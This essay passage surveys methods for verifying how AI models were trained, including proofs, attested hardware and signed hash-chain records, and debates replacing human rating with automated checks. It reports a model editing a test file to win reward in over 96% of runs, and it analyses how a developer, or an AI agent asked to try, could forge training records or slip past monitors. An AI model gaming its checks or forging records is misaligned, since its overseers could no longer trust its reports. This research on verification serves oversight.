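Checking a proof can take less than a second, but producing it is slow. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small part added to the model, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run that takes about four minutes would take nearly three days. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover also allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total per step, although it can work through the layers one at a time.

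The proof also covers a slightly different computation from the one GPUs normally perform. Existing systems use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, while GPUs use floating-point numbers, whose precision varies with their size. The proof hides the data but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of the proof encodes this procedure, which many developers treat as a trade secret.

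A proof that covers only the finished model takes less computation. In a method that Xia and colleagues describe, the developer proves that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation required does not depend on how many updates the training took, and the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 131 seconds. But a model can achieve that result whether or not it learned from Reyes's labels.

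### Attested hardware

If a program in a trusted execution environment hashes its training data and counts its own updates, the environment's signed report supports claims about both. Recent Nvidia GPUs can be used this way. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an outsider checks one report on the main processor's software and another on the GPU, and the machine encrypts data sent between the two processors.

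This adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Both figures are for answering users' questions, so they are only a rough guide to the overhead in training. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the machines, since the TEE.fail attack could forge this kind of report.

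Older GPUs can't produce such reports. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) works around this by keeping the model and the random choices inside a protected main processor and sending the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The protected processor recalculates a random sample of the GPU's results.

| Approach | What it can prove | Cost | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and replay | The replayed parts follow from the recorded data | Storage, and repeating part of the training | Whoever inspects the confidential files, and the record of the parts that nobody replayed |
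| Zero-knowledge proof | Every step followed the committed procedure on the committed data | About 1,000 times the computation, for fine-tuning | The cryptography, and the match between the proved arithmetic and the real training |
| Attested hardware | A particular machine loaded a particular program | A few per cent, in tests of running models | The manufacturer and whoever guards the machine |

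### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, reduces the overhead of replay enough to run it alongside normal training. It has three parties. The Trainer runs the training and may try to cheat. The Prover is a program on the Trainer's computers that records each update. The Trainer may control most of the Prover, but not the small component that signs the record. The Verifier is an outsider who checks the finished record and needs a copy of the model's starting parameters.

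For each update, the system works as follows:

1. The Prover records a fingerprint of the current parameters, another of the optimiser's state, and hashes of the data that the Trainer declares.
2. The Trainer performs the update, and the Prover records fingerprints of the result.
3. The Prover hashes what it has just recorded, together with earlier records and a secret, to produce a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the update.
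4. In a replay, the Prover runs the declared training program again on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the parameters, the whole state of the optimiser, and one parameter picked at random.
5. The Prover signs the record and adds it to the chain.

The choice in step 3 depends on results the Prover has already recorded, so the Trainer can't limit its cheating to updates that won't be replayed.

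The records form a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of the one before. If the Trainer alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the one in record 501. The Trainer would then have to re-sign every later record, but each signing key works only once. The Prover derives the next key by hashing the old one, and nobody can reverse that calculation. The Verifier also checks that the parameters at the end of each update match those at the start of the next, and that the final model's fingerprint is in the chain.

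The Verifier needs to see the training program's hash, but not the program itself. The Prover also measures the program's size, because a Trainer could otherwise hide a whole dataset inside the program and declare no data.

### Fingerprints of the parameters

Hashing billions of parameters at every update would be slow. The Prover instead multiplies them by fixed random numbers, adds up the products and hashes the much smaller set of sums. As a simplified example, take three parameters, 4, 1 and 2, and the fixed numbers 1, 2 and 3:

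4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12

Changing any one parameter changes the sum, so a forger who wants to keep it at 12 has to change at least two, for example by raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1. To keep 100 different sums over a longer row unchanged, the forger has to change at least 101 parameters. Liu and Sharma rely on this to rule out small, well-hidden changes.

### Searching for a text in the record

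The hashes of the data let the Verifier ask whether training used a particular text. The Prover converts each token to a number and computes a short code for every run of a set number of tokens. For a run of three tokens numbered 4, 1 and 2, the code might be the remainder when 412 is divided by 97, which is 24. Real codes use much larger numbers, so different texts almost never share a code.

The hospital could compute the codes for the reply that Reyes wrongly approved and search for them. A match shows that training used the reply. If there is no match and the chain accounts for every update, training did not use that exact text. The same search could show that a developer had kept a benchmark's questions out of its training data. But the search would miss a paraphrase, because different tokens give different codes.

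Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, recording the training increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times the size of that model.

The tests covered pretraining, not reinforcement learning. The design should work for any update that a program can repeat, but in reinforcement learning the declared data would include the model's answers and their rewards. The chain would show which rewards the update used, but a separate record would have to show that the checker computed them.

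### How often a forgery escapes

Suppose the Prover replays each update with a probability of 1%, and every replay of a forged update exposes it. One forged update escapes 99% of the time. If a Trainer forges 300 updates, the probability that all of them escape is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The chance of detection doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a Trainer who forges 300 updates is as likely to be caught in a run of a million updates as in a run of a thousand. A Trainer who forges only 10 escapes detection about 90% of the time. The method is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than at catching a developer who slips Reyes's one label back into training.

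A Trainer with a 5% chance of escaping could also repeat the whole run until it escaped, which would take about 20 attempts on average. To prevent this, the component that signs the record generates a new random number for each run. The Verifier registers only one attempt for each number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

Liu and Sharma's formal guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. They prove that an honest run always passes, and that a run with k forged updates passes with probability at most εᵏ. In the worst case, where the forger changes only the parameters and leaves the optimiser's state correct,

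ε = 1 − p × g / N

where p is the chance of a replay, N is the number of parameters, and g is the smallest number that a forger must change to keep the fingerprint intact. If p is 0.01, N is 2 billion and g is 101, ε is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even 300 forged updates could then escape more than 99.9999% of the time without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee is weak because it assumes a forger who evades the fingerprint completely, which leaves only the comparison of one random parameter to expose the forgery. In a model with 2 billion parameters, that parameter will almost always be one the forger left unchanged. Liu and Sharma tested whether such a forger could still change the model's behaviour in a useful way. They searched for changes to a finished 100-million-parameter model that would alter its replies to chosen texts but not its fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed every altered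 model they report. In separate tests with a 1% replay rate, the system caught almost all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found harmful. The case for using the system on larger models therefore depends more on experiments with small models than on the proof.

It also depends on the component that signs the record. The formal proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that this component ran correctly. To save time, the working version instead uses an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled in a way meant to stop the person running it from extracting its keys or changing what it does. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. The Trainer controls the computer and, if it broke the obfuscation, could sign a false record in which every hash and signature matched.

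Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure may be enough reassurance for their public leaderboard of academic training runs, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could spend months trying to forge a record.

### How much computation, and for what

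Some laws regulate models according to how much computation was used to train them. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025 (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). Both relied on developers to report their own totals. If a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and reported 0.9 × 10²⁵, an outsider would have no technical way to show that the report was false.

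Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove the total computation used in training. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting parameters, a description of one training step and a limit on computation. During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results, while devices on the network cables hash the messages between computers. In the strongest version, the auditor owns these devices. Without the devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

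The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer answers with zero-knowledge proofs. Each proof includes a running total:

total after this step = total after the previous step + operations in this step

A proof fails if the total exceeds the limit. The developer could use the same method to prove claims about the run's purpose, such as that it included no reinforcement learning or that a public filter would flag only a small share of the data.

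The auditor checks only a random sample here too, which keeps the cost of the proofs down. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is about 10⁻²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the GPUs give identical results every time. They think a working version is possible in about 36 months.

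Nobody has built the complete system, and its designers list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation of how each parameter should change, was done correctly for even a million parameters. Other researchers have done this for larger models, but with the simplified arithmetic that this design is meant to avoid. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning after pretraining, where most of the relevant training signals have their effect.

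A proof about a declared run also does not show whether the developer did other training elsewhere. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* addresses this problem for a treaty between rival states. Guards and sensors would monitor the data centres, and network devices would record hashes of all the traffic. Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and check that the machine could return it, to show that the memory had no room for hidden work.

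Cankaya proposes sending samples of the work to at least three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The result would be released only if all the computers agreed. The proposal doesn't rely on reports from trusted hardware, because rival governments are unlikely to trust one another's chip makers. Checking 300 random samples would detect a 1% rate of violations about 95% of the time, however large the data centre. But a mismatch could also come from a faulty chip, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how to tell an accident from cheating.

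*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show only that a data centre is not training a frontier model. It relies on the idea that the work of serving users divides naturally into separate parts, while frontier training does not.

As of 2026, these schemes are still designs and partial prototypes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many international AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. That may be right for simple rules backed by inspections, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no technical means of checking a developer's claims about its data and procedure.

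### Developers' own summaries

Today, outsiders mostly get a description that the developer wrote. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary is an attestation. The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to be accurate, much as truth-in-advertising laws do for Milgrom's salesman, but readers can't rerun anything to confirm the summary.

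Voluntary descriptions have the same weakness. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found that developers tend to make general and unverifiable claims about their data, especially the data for fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning. A label like Reyes's would enter at those stages.

The hospital can still learn where the data came from by reading a summary such as "Answers reviewed by licensed pharmacists". It can't learn this from a hash, which only identifies a file. A developer could honestly prove that it trained on the file with a certain hash even if crowdworkers had written everything in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". The hospital therefore needs proof that the developer trained on the file and someone to vouch for the file's contents.

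### Human judgement inside a proof

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory experiment. It shows that, in a standard theoretical model, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every such computation, even if the prover and verifier may work for much longer than the computation took. But if the source signs each answer, the developer can prove that it used the signed answers correctly without revealing them.

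In Reyes's case, the developer could prove that training used her signed approval exactly as declared, but the approval would still be a mistake. The proof has the same limit when the signal comes from a checker. In the pencil problem, a perfect proof of training would establish that the model was rewarded for giving the mistyped answer, 81.

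## Should checks replace vouching?

Even with a perfect record of training, a developer still has to choose the signals. Reviewers and raters make many mistakes, so a developer might want to drop them and reward only what a program can check. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. A signal is a better ground for trust the less it depends on particular people's honesty and skill.
2. Checks depend on people's honesty and skill less than vouching does.
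3. Programs can check enough of what people want from models.

If all three are true, developers should replace vouched signals with checks.

### The case for replacement

Anyone who doubts that 79 pencils remain can redo the sum, but checking Reyes's approval of a reply requires another pharmacist. People's judgement can also become less reliable as models change. In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, although they spent as much time on each.

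The most influential case for the power of checks is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) by the AI researcher Jason Wei. He starts from tasks, such as sudoku, that are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
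- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Under these conditions, a developer can make many updates to a model, and each carries a lot of information. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves its solutions by guessing and checking. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

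Easy checking can also make an unreliable model useful, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in ten attempts, and checking an attempt takes a minute. A programmer who would need five hours to write the program can get one from the model in about ten minutes. But the check has to be accurate as well as quick. If it accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are right is only

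0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to expert approval itself as "prejudgement", because the expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A model trained this way can't discover better strategies that its raters don't recognise. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action. For example, a health assistant's reward might combine its user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. To show what learning from experience can achieve, they cite AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof system.

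Wei, Silver and Sutton do not defend the whole argument for replacing vouching with checks. Wei's law concerns how easily a model learns a task, not whether anyone should trust the result. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback determine which measurements count and how much, so a person's word would still guide the training.

### Whether relying on people is a defect

Silver and Sutton count some personal reports as grounded rewards. If a user reports that a cake was tasty or that a headache has eased, the report measures a consequence of the model's advice. It is also an attestation, because nobody else can check what she tasted or felt. The developer wants to know about her experience, so depending on her in particular is not a defect here.

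Value judgements are harder to classify. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have answers that are true independently of what anyone thinks. Even if such answers exist, there is no known procedure that gives everyone who runs it the same verdict on a disputed moral question. A developer who wants a model to reflect a community's values has to ask its members, and replacing them with a program would change the question.

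The premise also leaves out the value of having someone to answer for a mistake. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Even if the chatbot rarely made mistakes, the passenger would still have needed someone to put this one right.

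A defender of checks can reply that a company can take responsibility for a program. If a developer does this for its checker, a patient harmed by the resulting model has someone to question, even though nobody vouched for any single label. The need for someone to answer for harm is a reason to name a responsible person or company, but it doesn't require people to rate outputs one by one. For questions of fact, depending less on individuals is still an advantage, other things being equal.

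### Who vouches for the check

People also have to vouch for the specification and the reference answers behind a check. This weakens the claim that checks depend less on people, but defenders of checks can reasonably reply that examining a specification once takes much less work than examining every output.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run scored about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different questions. At one minute per item, a person would need about 89,000 hours to rate all the answers, but only about 3,500 to examine all the reference answers. Other developers could then reuse the corrected reference answers. OpenAI adds that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect now than even a short time ago, because better models can help find them.

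How much work a check saves depends on how many outputs its specification covers. One rule for comparing numbers can check the answers to every arithmetic problem, but each software repair needs its own tests. OpenAI found that these tests do not always match the written issue, and examining them may take longer than reading a single repair by a model.

A fault in a specification affects every answer it covers, but correcting it once fixes them all. Checks generally depend less on people's honesty and skill than vouching does, if the specification is simple enough to examine and somebody examines it.

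### Whether the checkable part is the part that matters

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared a check with the judgement of people who maintain the code in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a software project. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

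METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. It also cautions that the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. So the result does not show a fundamental limit on what such agents can do. But if a developer used these tests as the only reward, the repairs that maintainers would reject would get the same reward as the ones they would accept.

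Wei supports verifier's law by observing that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly measured progress on checkable tasks, so there are few results on other tasks for comparison. The law may still be true, but AI's success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that checks cover most of what people want.

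### Whether checking is easier than producing

Wei accepts that checking something is sometimes harder than producing it. Someone can write an essay faster than a reader can check all its facts. Anyone can propose a diet of "only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

The intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes partly from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that some of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution. Problems outside NP need not follow this pattern. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it stops.

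A developer can get around this difficulty by accepting only programs that obviously stop or come with a proof that they do, and sending back anything she can't follow. In training, this policy would reject some good programs, but it would teach the model to write programs that people can check.

Replacing vouching with checks works less well when an output can look obviously right and still be wrong. In software security, for example, a programmer can often confirm a reported flaw by carrying out the attack. Confirming that no flaws remain is much harder, because the programmer has to rule out every possible one. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any wrong output that the check accepts.

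### Making more tasks checkable

Defenders of replacement can answer that tasks that are hard to check now may become checkable. Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, reading a program for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, running them takes seconds.

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that checking will spread from proofs and code to the rest of knowledge work. Documents would come with a checklist on which Claude, Gemini and GPT had each marked whether the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. This could save readers time, but the checklist would mostly consist of attestations by models, which can make the same mistakes. It would come closer to verification if each factual claim had a source the reader could open, although sources would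 not help check readability.

Grounded rewards also extend the range of signals, but some arrive too late or cause too much harm to collect. For the warfarin question, the signal would be whether patients bleed, and a developer who waited for it would have to let the model give dangerous advice to real people. An expert's judgement is valuable here because it is available before anyone is harmed.

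### Combining checks with human examples

Some researchers try to keep the benefits of a check while using people's work to guide what it leaves out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained two models together. A generator produces answers, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given answer came from a set of demonstrations instead of the generator. The reward is

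reward = check × discriminator's probability

where the check is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A repair that passes its tests and looks 90% likely to be a programmer's work earns 0.9. A complete rewrite that passes but looks only 10% likely to be human earns 0.1, and a repair that fails earns nothing however natural it looks.

Damani and colleagues tried this on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human repair. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the check alone. The model trained on the check alone usually rewrote the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. With the combined reward, the repairs stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the discriminator alone produced small repairs but did not improve accuracy, so the model needed the check to learn which repairs worked.

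In a second task, the model wrote short stories, and a language model acting as judge compared each with a human story. A different, stronger judge put the model's win rate at 2% before this training and 22% after it. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much less varied, and more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. These win rates depend on a model's judgment, so only the bug-fixing result shows improvement on a check in the strict sense.

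In a third task, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it could also earn the reward by editing the test file. After ordinary training on examples and then training on the check, it cheated more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, it cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

An idealised discriminator shows why cheating stopped spreading. The probability it gives to a type of answer is

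share among demonstrations / (share among demonstrations + share among model outputs)

If 10% of demonstrations cheat and 90% of the model's outputs do, a cheating output gets a reward of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1. This reward falls as the model cheats more often. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote all the actual demonstrations, and about 10% of them contained cheating. Discouraging cheating therefore required someone to choose mostly honest examples, but people didn't have to write them.

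Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Training two models against each other can be unstable, and someone has to decide which features the discriminator compares. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, so the researchers gave it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. They also haven't tested the method with few demonstrations.

### Using checks only to penalise errors

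A second approach keeps the check but stops treating a pass as proof. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) consider checks whose failures are much more informative than their passes, such as a single software test, which can expose a faulty program but can't prove that a program is correct. Before training, they tested several checks on the outputs of a small model, Qwen3-4B. At least 95.8% of the outputs that failed a check were wrong, but so were 21% to 73% of those that passed.

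Ordinary GRPO would reward those wrong answers for passing. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, instead lowers the probability of answers that fail and gives no direct reward to any answer. It has two safeguards:

- The penalty fades once an answer has become less probable than it was under the original model. This prevents training from suppressing the same answer without limit.
- The strength of the penalty depends on the share of answers to the question that passed. If 4 of 16 pass, the 12 failures get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the model learns nothing from the question, because lowering the probability of every answer would give no sign of what to do instead.

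Xu and colleagues tested two models on five sets of programming, logic and mathematics problems. They measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. The smaller model averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. NOPO beat the other methods they tested in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem set. GRPO did slightly better in the tenth, which used competition mathematics. There, the model checked its own answers and caught only 9% of its mistakes, so NOPO had few failures to learn from.

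The choice of pass@16 favours NOPO. The smaller model's results on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, differ when the user gets only one attempt.

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 | Solved within 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is better for a user who takes the first answer. NOPO helps a user who can generate many answers and recognise the right one, but recognising it requires a better check than the one used in training.

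NOPO also depends on a failed test meaning that the answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues treat every failed programming test as proof of an error, but OpenAI's reviewers found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject valid repairs. With tests like those, NOPO would suppress correct answers. It also never penalises a wrong answer that passes every check, so such a shortcut could survive, although it would not be rewarded. People still have to vouch for the tests, but only that a failure means an error, which is easier than vouching that a pass means success.

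### Whether human judgement can be eliminated

Li and colleagues argue that some human judgement must remain however good checks become. They define an "anchor" as a point where an autonomous system takes in outside information or a standard that people have authorised. Their central proof has the same structure as Moya and colleagues' proof about accepted errors, with the system's own record in place of the training log. If two possible runs leave identical records, but the system has kept to its goal in only one, a monitor that reads only the record must be wrong about one of the runs. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

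In a paper's reference list, for example, an entry with authors, a title and a journal looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Readers can find out only by searching outside the document.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such runs are possible, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also shows a need for outside information, but a program can supply this instead of a person, for example by searching a library catalogue for the missing paper. Li and colleagues accept that sensors, data and programs can carry people's standards into a system. For tasks such as checking proofs, they think the need for anchors during operation can approach zero.

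They bring human judgement into the argument through a different premise. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes and whose goals come from a "principal", the person or institution with the authority to set them. They conclude that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise goals. This normative claim is reasonable, but the proof about records does not establish it. They largely assume it by choosing to study systems with a human principal.

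The argument also leaves open how much human judgement is needed. A developer who approves one specification, and can later change it, has kept the required authority even if a program scores every output. Involving a person also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their argument therefore allows checks to replace nearly all ratings, as long as a person sets the standard.

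### Sorting code

How far checks should replace vouching depends on the task. Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. A checker can run the program and confirm that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before, and that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. The checker needs no stored answers. It has to test both conditions because an empty list would pass a test of order alone.

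Checking that a list is in order also takes less computation than sorting it. For a million numbers, checking takes 999,999 comparisons, while a standard sorting method needs about 20 million. The checker covers only the lists it is run on, but a formal proof could cover every list.

Somebody still has to vouch for a few choices, such as whether the largest number should come first, but a sceptic can read the specification in a minute. All three premises of the replacement argument hold here, and paying people to rate the outputs would help with little except readability. To make the outputs more readable, a developer could instead use human-written programs as demonstrations, as Damani and colleagues did.

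### A medical summary

Suppose a model condenses a patient's 40-page medical record into one page for a hospital doctor. A program can check whether every drug and dose in the summary also appears in the record. A mismatch is strong evidence of an error, but a pass is weak evidence of a good summary because the check can't detect omissions. If the patient has arrived with a bleed, the summary could leave out the blood thinner warfarin and still pass.

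A rule that every summary must list all blood thinners would catch that omission. Clinicians could write many such rules, and each would move part of the task from vouching to checking. But which details matter depends on why the patient has come, and no list of rules is likely to cover every case. Replacing vouching entirely would be a mistake, because the part of the task that can be checked is useful but isn't the part that matters most.

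A better design would use the check mainly to penalise errors, as NOPO does, and let clinicians judge which facts the summary should include. The developer would have to measure the clinicians' error rate on summaries with known omissions. Li and colleagues' proof also applies if the patient stopped taking warfarin last week and nobody recorded it. The record would be the same either way, so neither a program nor a clinician could detect the mistake by reading it, and someone would have to ask the patient.

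### Advice on a moral dilemma

In the last case, a woman asks a model whether to give up her job to care for her father, who wants to stay at home. A program can check some of the facts in the reply, such as the amount of a carer's allowance, and the developer can penalise the reply if it gets them wrong. But two replies with the same correct facts might give opposite advice, and no reference answer would settle which is better.

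A grounded reward would not settle the moral question either. The woman could report a year later whether she was glad she had followed the advice, and she would be the authority on that. But her father might feel differently, and her satisfaction would not show that she had treated him fairly. If the developer rewarded only satisfaction, it would be answering part of the moral question without saying so.

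The case for replacing people is weakest here, because their values are part of what the signal has to represent. Any one rater can still be wrong, so a developer could ask raters with different views whether a reply takes both the woman's and her father's interests seriously, and keep their disagreements instead of reducing them to one score. It could also publish the raters' instructions, so that users could see, and object to, the values it had chosen to reward.
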